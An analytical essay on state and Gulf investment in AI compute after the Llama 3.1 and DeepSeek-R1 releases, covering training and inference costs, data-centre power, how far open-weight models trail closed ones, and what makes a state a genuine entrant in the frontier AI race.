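# Sovereign and Gulf investment in AI compute after the DeepSeek-R1 and Llama releases

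## The open model releases and the state programmes of 2025

Since 2023 a growing number of governments have paid for AI computing power, AI models or both, usually calling this "sovereign AI". The largest announcements came in 2025, when the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, the European Union and several individual countries unveiled plans for AI data centres within months of one another. These followed the January release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that came close to the best American systems and that anyone could download for free. Capable free models may have led new states to conclude that they too could compete to build the most powerful AI, or that they had no need to because they could run someone else's model. A state would have to buy different things in each case, because making a model and using one require different resources.

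### From training to use

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a long process in which the network processes examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The trained weights are stored in a file. OpenAI keeps the file for its best models on its own servers and sells access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone may then download, run and modify it within the terms of a licence. Nobody can recall the model afterwards. The report counts this as a risk, because users can also remove the safeguards, but a government that worries about losing a foreign supplier may see it as the main attraction.

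Training a model from scratch, starting from random weights, takes the most hardware and normally happens in one place. The safety report puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. Thousands of chips each process a share of the data and calculate changes to the weights. They must combine their results before any of them can continue, so slow links leave expensive chips idle. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, in a specially wired cluster of 24,000 housed in a single building.

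Decentralized training over the internet looks like a poor alternative. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, calculates that training V3, the DeepSeek model on which R1 was built, would take about 5,000 years with the plain method over typical home internet connections. Engineers can shorten this by letting each site run for hundreds of steps before sharing updates, and by compressing those updates. Even so, by the end of 2025 the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing that went into frontier models, the most capable at the time. The one serious exception is in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which proposes splitting a frontier run among several sites with a few hundred megawatts each and rejects the common belief that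 it needs one contiguous site. That is an option for a company with several giant data centres, but does little for a country with a dozen university clusters.

Further training of a finished model is less demanding, and it is how DeepSeek made R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company took the V3 base model and set it mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, a program marked them, and the training algorithm adjusted the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The first version's average score on the AIME, a hard American competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Much of the computing in this kind of training goes into producing the attempts, which separate machines can do without constant contact. Epoch AI cites a run by the company Prime Intellect that used more than 800 machines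 over the internet. Developers can also adapt an existing open-weight model to a language, country or task by training it further, and someone else has already paid for the most expensive stage. Further training still requires a base model, however, and DeepSeek had trained V3 itself.

Inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, is the easiest work to spread across separate groups of chips, because each copy of the model needs closely linked chips but the copies need not exchange anything. vLLM's *DeepSeek R1*, a guide to serving the model with a free program, includes a configuration for running R1 on one group of eight chips. For heavier traffic, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system of 96 H100s in 12 servers, well under 1% of the number of chips on which Meta trained its largest Llama. Each server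 read about 52,300 tokens (fragments of words) a second and wrote about 22,300.

A country can therefore begin with a few servers and add more wherever it has power. But a company with millions of users worldwide can fill an enormous data centre with inference alone. Because the size of a site does not show whether anyone trains frontier models there, most of the 2025 announcements are hard to interpret.

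### Chips and megawatts

Chip counts are misleading because a new chip does several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's theoretical maximum of 8-bit operations per second with that of an H100, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI computing at the end of 2025.

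Governments and companies more often announce a site's power. IT power is the electricity that the chips, servers and network equipment draw at full load. Total facility power also includes cooling and other losses. Epoch AI assumes that its peak is 1.2 times the IT power at large cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere. A "one-gigawatt" site may therefore have a full gigawatt for computing or little more than 700 megawatts, depending on which figure the owner means, and press releases often leave this unclear.

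Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, estimated that a 5-gigawatt campus would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips (The National, 2025). That is 500 chips per megawatt, or 2 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment. Older chips draw less. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, which Epoch AI multiplies by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and the network, so the 16,000 chips behind Llama 3 needed roughly 20 megawatts of IT power. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), an Amazon-built data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, used by Anthropic, had about 1,037 megawatts by November 2026, some fifty times as much. Epoch AI estimates capital costs of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At these rates, 100 megawatts would support about 50,000 B200s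 and cost nearly $4 billion.

### Llama and R1

Meta brought out the first Llama in February 2023, a date that *LLMs4All* (2025) gives in its survey of language models. The early versions were useful without being among the best. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said that Llama 2, from 2023, had matched only an older generation of models, as Digital Trends' *Meta unveils Llama 3.1, its biggest and best open source model yet* reported. That changed on 23 July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, whose name gives the number of its weights in billions. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) presents it as the first open model at the frontier, and independent scoring bears this out: Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* places it second of the 67 models that the group tracked at the time. (It now stands 169th of 248.)

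On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, one of a new class of "reasoning" models that write out long intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek (2025) reported that it performed on par with o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had released in full the month before. DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use and modification with almost no conditions. It also published six smaller models, trained on R1's output, for users with less hardware. For access through its own servers, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. VentureBeat compared these prices with $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much.

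DeepSeek-R1 caused a greater stir than Llama 3.1, although Llama 3.1 had put a free model near the top of the rankings six months earlier. Llama 3.1 gave governments little indication of their own prospects, because Meta was an American company with one of the largest stocks of AI chips in the world, and nobody doubted that such a company could train a frontier model. DeepSeek was a latecomer in a country to which the United States restricted sales of advanced chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the base model was trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a reduced version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Meta had used H100s, and about eight times as many. The low training cost that the press repeated was for the same run, though the figure was incomplete.

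DeepSeek also published its method, while OpenAI had kept the workings of o1 secret. A minister could conclude that the leading developers' advantage was smaller than it looked, or simply that a very good model was now available for free. This explanation of the surprise is inferred from the two releases, not from officials' accounts.

### What governments announced in 2025

The dates below for Europe and the Gulf come from the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) and Saudi Gazette's *Crown Prince launches HUMAIN, new PIF-owned AI company to drive global innovation* (2025). *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the American and French plans. The remaining entries draw on an index of state-backed projects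 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, in *The Rise of Sovereign AI* and its companion piece *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

- **January:** OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres in the United States.
- **February:** France announces €109 billion in AI investment commitments.
- **11 February:** The European Commission proposes four AI "gigafactories" for training very large models, with a €20 billion fund.
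- **12 May:** Saudi Arabia launches Humain, an AI company that belongs to its sovereign wealth fund.
- **15 May:** The UAE and the United States unveil a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with a first phase of 1 gigawatt.
- **During the year:** India begins the projects that later produce the models Sarvam and Param2.
- **November:** Abu Dhabi's government announces a cloud for its own AI work, with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips.
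- **December:** South Korea's programme yields A.X K1, a 519-billion-weight model that a consortium under SK Telecom trained from scratch.

These are the prominent cases in a much longer list. CNAS counted 51 new projects in the second half of 2025, more than in any other half-year since its records begin in 2023, and 184 in all by mid-2026. It warns that the published totals mix early roadmaps and statements of intent with signed contracts and money already spent. Stargate, the largest item above, is mainly a private venture. It is relevant here chiefly because a 1-gigawatt cluster inside the Abu Dhabi campus was later named Stargate UAE after it.

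### Three explanations

The case that open releases widened the AI race starts with cost. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that DeepSeek showed the leaders' spending to be technically unnecessary, and that many states could afford to build models as good as the leading open ones. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, supports a more modest version. It estimates that a middle-income country could train a "usable" model on H100s for $8 million to $14 million, but puts the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. This supports the claim that more countries will train models, but leaves open whether any of them will catch the leaders. CNAS knew of 21 state-backed projects to train models from scratch by June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024, but judges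 that all of them lag far behind the frontier.

The opposite view is that the releases led states to adopt existing models rather than train their own. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that most countries can realistically control how and where a model runs, and the data that passes through it, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. On this view, a free, high-quality model makes training look like a poor use of money, and computing power for inference is the sensible purchase. The record of model projects fits this fairly well. Where governments disclose what they built on, CNAS finds that most adapted a foreign open-weight model. However, a country can both develop its own models and adopt foreign ones. The UAE has released its own open models, including Falcon, and also appears in the CNAS data as a user of Qwen, the open-weight family from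 China's Alibaba.

Both explanations assume that the open releases caused the spending, which they may not have. Humain launched the day before President Trump arrived in Riyadh, on a trip where, Fortune (2025) reported, he wanted another $400 billion of Saudi investment in the United States on top of a promised $600 billion. Diplomacy and the wish to diversify an oil economy could account for much of the Gulf spending. Outside the Gulf, Chatham House points to distrust of American cloud companies and of the laws that bind them, which pushes governments towards both domestic data centres and open models. The timing also gives some reason to doubt that the releases were the cause, since in the CNAS index infrastructure projects began to pull away from model projects in mid-2024, half a year before R1.

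Fear of losing access has since become a stronger motive. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in June 2026 the US government required licences for foreign use of Anthropic's two most advanced models, and that the company switched them off for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones. This happened more than a year after the Gulf announcements, so it may explain why governments keep spending but not why they started.

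## What DeepSeek showed about the cost of catching up

The claim that latecomers can compete with the leading AI developers could mean that they can match the best models of a year ago, that they can keep doing so with each new generation, or that they can overtake the leaders. These would cost very different amounts, and DeepSeek's published figures are direct evidence only of the cost of matching year-old models.

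### The final training runs

The low cost that the press repeated, $5.576 million, comes from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024), which came out a month before R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. On DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, that is about 57 days with every chip running. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, took 2.664 million of those hours. Teaching V3 to handle long documents took 119,000, and post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Because the company trained V3 on its own cluster, the result is an estimate of what a customer would have paid to rent the same chips for the same time.

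A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the cost of the reinforcement learning (training in which the model's answers to problems are marked) that turned V3 into R1. Training the first model, R1-Zero, took 512 H800s for about 198 hours. Training R1 took the same number of chips for about 80 hours, and DeepSeek used another 5,000 GPU-hours to produce training data. The total was about 147,000 GPU-hours, or about $294,000 at $2 an hour, roughly a twentieth of the cost of V3.

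Together the two runs cost about $5.9 million, so *The End of the Foundation Model Era* is roughly right to put R1 at under $6 million. Its conclusion that R1 cost about a thousandth of the expected price is weaker, because it compares this sum with the $5 billion to $10 billion that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had projected in 2024 for the training runs of 2025 and 2026. Amodei was forecasting the cost of models larger than any that then existed, whereas DeepSeek had matched models already on sale.

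Simple arithmetic supports the 2.8 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for training V3, a figure some critics doubted. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, because its mixture-of-experts design sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the reported GPU-hours, the chips had to run at roughly a fifth of their theoretical maximum. That is an ordinary rate, within the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu (2026) assume for pretraining in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies a general cost formula to V3's size and gets 2.5 million GPU-hours,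 close to the reported figure.

DeepSeek saved a great deal of computing through engineering. V3 uses only some of its weights for each token, and using all of them would have required 18 times as much computing for the same data. The company also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than the usual 16-bit ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained using 30.84 million H100 hours. V3 performed as well or better and took about an eleventh of the hours, on a chip with slower connections to other chips.

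### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek stated that its figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. These omitted costs are large at every company for which estimates exist. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs for released models made up 9.6% of spending on research and development computing at OpenAI. At two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. If DeepSeek's share fell in the same range, the computing behind V3 cost between about $25 million and $58 million. This range is rough because the shares cover a year's worth of models and the estimates have wide margins of error.

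DeepSeek also had chips that would not appear in a year's computing bill. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that it was among the few Chinese companies that had at least 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by 2021, before the United States began restricting sales in 2022, as Swanson and Tobin report in *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?* The H800 was legal to export to China for about a year after the restrictions began, and Chinese companies stockpiled it. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 H100s as well, but that was a guess, and Swanson and Tobin found no evidence that DeepSeek had used smuggled chips. At Epoch AI's rates, even a new cluster the size of the 2,048 H800s would cost around $100 million and draw about 2.6 megawatts.

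Experience may have mattered more than hardware. DeepSeek had already tested two central parts of V3's design, its mixture of experts and a method for compressing the model's working memory, in the earlier V2. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* traces the low cost to the engineers' previous work on Fire-Flyer, a computing cluster they designed to be cheap. They also used an early model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning. A ministry that rented 2,048 chips for two months would have none of this earlier work to build on. Liang said that the company's problem was the bans on chip shipments and had never been money.

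A newcomer could still save something by copying DeepSeek's published methods, because it would not have to repeat every failed experiment. Denain and Wu looked for signs of these savings, reasoning that a company behind the leaders should spend less on exploration and a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

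### A V3 run on a national cluster

A government with a cluster of 24,000 H100-equivalents could supply the 2.788 million GPU-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 in 116 hours, or just under five days. V3's hours need no conversion because the H800 chips it was trained on have the same peak speed as the H100. Meta used a cluster of this size for Llama 3, and JUPITER, the European supercomputer in Germany, is close to it in size.

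This ideal case assumes that 24,000 chips work almost twelve times as fast as 2,048. In practice, the chips in the larger cluster would spend more time waiting for one another, and more of them would fail. Even if the run took three times as long, it would end within about two weeks. A government without such a cluster could rent a smaller one for two months, which would cost a small part of most national research budgets. Many states could have afforded the final run of V3, and quite a few could also have afforded the $25 million to $58 million.

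SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, rates DeepSeek's V3 as level with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and matches V3 with Claude 3 Opus, which is 9.8 months older. On either measure, DeepSeek reached the frontier of spring 2024 at the end of that year. This is good evidence that a latecomer that already has a skilled team can match models less than a year old for tens of millions of dollars, but weaker evidence about states that would have to build the team first.

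### Training at the frontier in 2026

Leading developers now use far more computing than V3 took. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 150 times as many as V3. At V3's efficiency, a run that size would occupy the 24,000-chip cluster for about two years. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and computing for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a larger run has probably taken place without being reported, as most leading developers no longer publish the size of their runs. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg estimates from Epoch AI's data to July 2026 that the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023.

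Final training runs are also a minority of spending at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose total budgets are far larger. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic's spending then rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

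Epoch AI's estimates of the computing that each leading developer used at the end of 2025 allow a direct comparison with the national cluster:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Multiple of a 24,000-chip cluster |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 73 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 50 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 42 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 26 |

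The ranges around these medians are wide, and the totals include chips that serve customers. Even so, the gap is so large that OpenAI could have repeated V3's training in under two hours with its whole fleet running at perfect efficiency.

Companies can follow the leaders while spending much less than they do. MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025, against about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024. Both companies release strong open-weight models. Their spending is a better guide to the annual cost of keeping up than the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3, although it excludes salaries and the use of any hardware that Z.ai owns. The figures are also more than a year old, and budgets in this field multiply each year.

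### How far behind open-weight models are

A good measure of how far followers trail is the time the best open-weight models take to match closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes each major open-weight model's score on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. By this method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Kimi K3, a July 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 95. R1 was therefore further behind the frontier than Llama had been, although it caused a greater shock.

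On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so it is smallest on the day of release.

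Other tests give longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects results from the group's capability index and a separate set of cybersecurity tests. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes Mozilla's result, which is based on the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

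| Source | Test | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability index, first months of 2026 | 4 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Mozilla's estimate from task length, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
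| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The most informative result in the table is probably that open models lag further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the longer lag on private ones suggests that headline scores overstate how good open models are. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Three months is therefore the low end, and the true gap may be well over half a year.

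Still, the gap has stayed within a range of months while the leaders' budgets have multiplied, which supports the idea that latecomers as a group can follow. The comparison always uses the best open-weight model at the time, and the maker of that model changes. Meta had the best open model in mid-2024 and no longer has even the best American one. A state that funds a single developer cannot expect to keep the pace set by a dozen competing companies.

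### What the followers depend on

Moonshot is the clearest case of a close follower. It rents the computing it trains on and prefers providers outside China, where it can use Nvidia chips that the United States bars Nvidia from selling in China. A US rule that began to close this route on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with more computing than roughly 750 H100s provide. That threshold is little more than a third of the cluster that trained V3.

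Moonshot thinks the usual six months between its major releases could become twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to a person with knowledge of its operations cited in a Reuters report (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). The same person said capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall, and estimated that the next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has not commented. According to another report, the company abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

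A longer interval between flagship releases would widen the gap quickly. If each flagship arrived three months behind the frontier and nothing came out in between, the lag just before the next release would reach nine months with a release every six months, and fifteen with one every twelve. Smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro would reduce the lag, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that remote computing matters most for the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

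Whether Chinese chips could replace Nvidia's is uncertain. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that developers including Z.ai and DeepSeek were working with Huawei on training systems, and that 2027 would be critical in showing whether these systems can sustain long training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, still has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

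Followers may also rely on the leaders' models through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The developer then gets cheaply what the stronger model's maker paid to discover. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Z.ai. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the White House alleged Moonshot had improperly used both Nvidia chips and an Anthropic model to make Kimi K3. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own design changes. It is hard to determine how much distillation contributed, but the Business Times' sources say that stronger safeguards against it have slowed both Moonshot and Z.ai. If they are right, part of the low cost of catching up came from distillation, which the leaders can limit.

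Latecomers can stay within months of the leaders, but they need new advanced chips for every generation, and the United States can interrupt the supply. A government that buys one large cluster has paid for perhaps one or two generations.

### Overtaking the leaders

The strongest evidence of a latecomer taking the lead comes from Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But Moonshot picked those benchmarks, and K3 came third, behind both models, in the independent Artificial Analysis ranking. By December, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points on Raschka's index, against 337 for the best open model.

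Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, explains why open models' strong scores do not turn into a lead. Open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, but by then the closed models have moved on to more valuable tasks, which leaves the open ones in "perpetual catch-up". Copying also works only while someone else is ahead. A developer that caught up would have to pay for the exploration it had been getting for free, and exploration made up about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research computing bill in 2024.

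xAI, a latecomer that started in 2023, joined the leading AI developers by building some of the biggest data centres in the world. In 2025 it carried out the largest training run on record. Many people had concluded from DeepSeek that catching up did not require building on this scale. A state with a large enough fund could try xAI's approach if it could obtain the chips, but the evidence from V3 and R1 gives it no reason to think that it could lead while spending less.

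## What counts as a state joining the AI race

Governments call most of their AI spending "sovereign", whether the money buys a supercomputer, a chatbot in the national language or a foreign company's data centre. The label therefore does little to identify states that are attempting what xAI did. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) compares defining the term to nailing jelly to a wall. Some governments use it to mean making every component themselves, which hardly any country could afford. Others mean only that they keep some leverage over their suppliers.

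### Four questions about sovereign compute

Sovereign compute is AI computing power that a state controls in at least one respect. It is easier to identify than a state's entry into the AI race, because one can ask where any group of chips is located, who owns them, who operates them and under whose law, and whose model runs on them.

A government has power over a site on its own soil because it can tax the building, inspect it or cut off its electricity. The owner collects the income, but if it has leased out every chip, it has nothing to train on until the lease ends. The operator runs the machines and can stop a customer's work, and its home government may be able to order it to do so. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that international law recognises a state's authority over its own companies abroad as well as over its territory. Under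 the US CLOUD Act, for example, American authorities can compel an American provider to hand over data stored in another country. A government that has downloaded a model's open weights keeps them whatever the developer does next, whereas a customer of a closed model can lose access suddenly, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

Four invented projects give four different sets of answers:

| Project | Location | Owner | Operator | Model |
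|---|---|---|---|---|
| A health ministry's cloud | At home | National pension fund | American company | Chinese, open-weight |
| A wealth fund's cluster in Norway | Abroad | The state | State-owned company | The state's own |
| A campus on leased land | At home | Foreign lab | Foreign lab | Foreign, closed |
| A defence ministry's server room | At home | The state | The ministry | American, open-weight |

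Each government could call its project sovereign. The health ministry's building and chips are in its own country, but American authorities could demand its patients' records. The wealth fund runs its own model on its own chips, but the Norwegian government could close the site. The landlord of the campus controls only the land. The defence ministry probably has the firmest control, although it uses only a few servers and a model it did not help make.

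Location is also a poor guide in practice. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 data centre projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, and found that American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of value was 56%. Domestic operators accounted for only 11% of the value of all the projects, though no operator could be identified for another 36%. About 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, so they added the American-run share of the rest (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48) and concluded that US law might reach about 76% of the total. That figure is rough because it uses investment value as a measure of computing power and because Chinese projects are hard to see from public sources. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf announcements.

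A fifth question, about who designed the chips, would hardly ever separate one country from another, because every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues could identify the processors used American designs. Stanford HAI does list the chip supplier's nationality among the meanings of compute sovereignty, but it is better to treat American export licences as a constraint on nearly everyone.

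Regulators have begun to write similar distinctions into law. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed in June, would grade cloud services at four levels of sovereignty. According to Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026), the lowest level requires storage and processing on infrastructure in the EU, the second requires demonstrated independence from other countries, and the third requires European ownership and control. Huynh's *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (2026) likens the levels to a price list. Malaysia has taken a different approach by hosting both Amazon and Alibaba data centres. This gives it an alternative if either the United States or China cuts off access, but exposes its data to the laws of both.

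A single sovereignty score would hide such trades. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) rates a country from 0 to 1 on data (D), compute (C), models (M) and local norms (N), and takes a weighted average of the four. Its formula for control over models is M = 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC, capped at 1, where x is spending on models, a measures how well the country turns that money into capacity, and θ measures how much its data and compute help. With D and C at 0.8 and θ at 0.5, a country that has never spent anything on models still scores 0.32 for control over them, because M equals θDC when x is zero. The score therefore can't be used to distinguish a country that trains models from one that owns a lot of servers, though it may be a sensible way to divide a budget among items that reinforce one another, which is its intended use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead uses the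 term "partial sovereignty" and describes which layers of the technology each country controls.

### Five roles a state can take

Control is only half of the matter, because a state can have a great deal of it and no interest in frontier models. What the state does with its money falls into five roles:

- A host provides land, power and buildings for chips that another country's company operates or uses. It earns rent and some bargaining power.
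- A shareholder buys part of a foreign AI lab. It receives a share of any profits, and has a say in what the lab does only if its shares carry enough votes.
- A buyer pays for computing time that domestic companies, universities and ministries then use for their own purposes.
- A trainer produces its own models from scratch, through a public institute or a company that it directs.
- An adopter runs models that others have made, often after adapting them to a language or a task.

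Most active states combine several roles. The UAE, for instance, is a host, a trainer and an adopter. India trains models and also rents American cloud services.

Hosts and shareholders can speed up the race without joining it. If a Gulf state supplies a gigawatt of power or several billion dollars to a leading American lab, that lab can train its next model sooner, and its competitors may respond, but the number of competitors stays the same. Someone worried about the pace of AI development might care more about this acceleration than about new entrants, but open-weight models have much less to do with it.

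### A test for a state entrant

Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, distinguishes the race to develop the most advanced AI from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. Bego thinks smaller countries are better placed in the last two, and an adopter with no chips of its own could do well in either. The claim that DeepSeek and Llama widened the race is interesting mainly if it refers to the first race.

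Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, object that AI competition has no finish line, and that a leader's advance often pulls its rivals along, because knowledge leaks through papers, staff moves and distillation. If they are right, a state cannot join the race by reaching some fixed level of performance. It has to try to stay near the leaders while they keep moving. A state entrant, then, meets four conditions at the same time:

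1. An institution that the state directs trains models.
2. That institution has enough computing power in one place for a training run near the frontier.
3. The state has declared that it aims to match the leaders, or its conduct makes this evident.
4. Its plans speed up when rivals advance.

Direction is the condition that most often needs judgement. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes simulation games in which players representing states usually raced by proxy, through companies. The institution can therefore be a company, and the state need not own all of it, but the state must be able to decide what it trains. Government backing of the kind that Mistral has in France, or Cohere in Canada, does not meet this condition unless it comes with that power. By this standard the United States is not a state entrant either, since private companies run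 its leading labs. If a private company in France became a frontier developer, it would matter a great deal, but the French state would have entered the race only through that company's decisions.

The amount of compute needed to qualify changes every year. At DeepSeek-V3's efficiency, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 175,000 H100s to finish in 100 days, and Grok 4 is already well over a year old. The chips might be split across a few large sites with fast links. It matters more that the institution can use the chips itself, so a tenant's chips on the state's land do not count, however many there are.

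Declared AI ambitions are easy to find but hard to interpret. Chatham House reports that Saudi Arabia wants to be an AI superpower by 2030, and attributes similar ambitions to Israel. Neither country would have to match OpenAI's models to achieve this, since it might become a superpower in data centres or military robotics. Mistral criticises the "religious" obsession with human-level AI while promoting itself as a frontier company. An institution's budget, its hiring and the models it compares its own against are better evidence of its aims than speeches.

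The condition about rivals comes from the study of arms races. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more countries, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic forces. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year and arms races above 10%. By that measure, the 2021 article found no arms race in military AI, on which the United States spent about 0.7% of its defence budget in 2020. Wallace's thresholds don't suit an industry in which computing budgets multiply each year, but his requirement that rivalry cause the growth still applies. Meta reportedly set up war rooms to work out DeepSeek's methods after R1 came out. A state in the race ought to react similarly, by setting an earlier deadline, planning a larger cluster or announcing a new budget soon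 after a rival's release.

There is also a practical reason to require that a state adjust its plans in response to its rivals. The computing used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so a cluster that could finish a frontier training run in 100 days would need 500 days for the next year's. A state that carries out a fixed five-year plan on schedule therefore drops out of the race during the second year. It also gives its rivals less reason to accelerate, because they can see that it will not respond.

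This condition is the hardest to check. Nearly every government has raised its AI budget since 2023, and an increase that follows a foreign release may have been planned long before. A change to an existing plan is much stronger evidence than the announcement of a new one.

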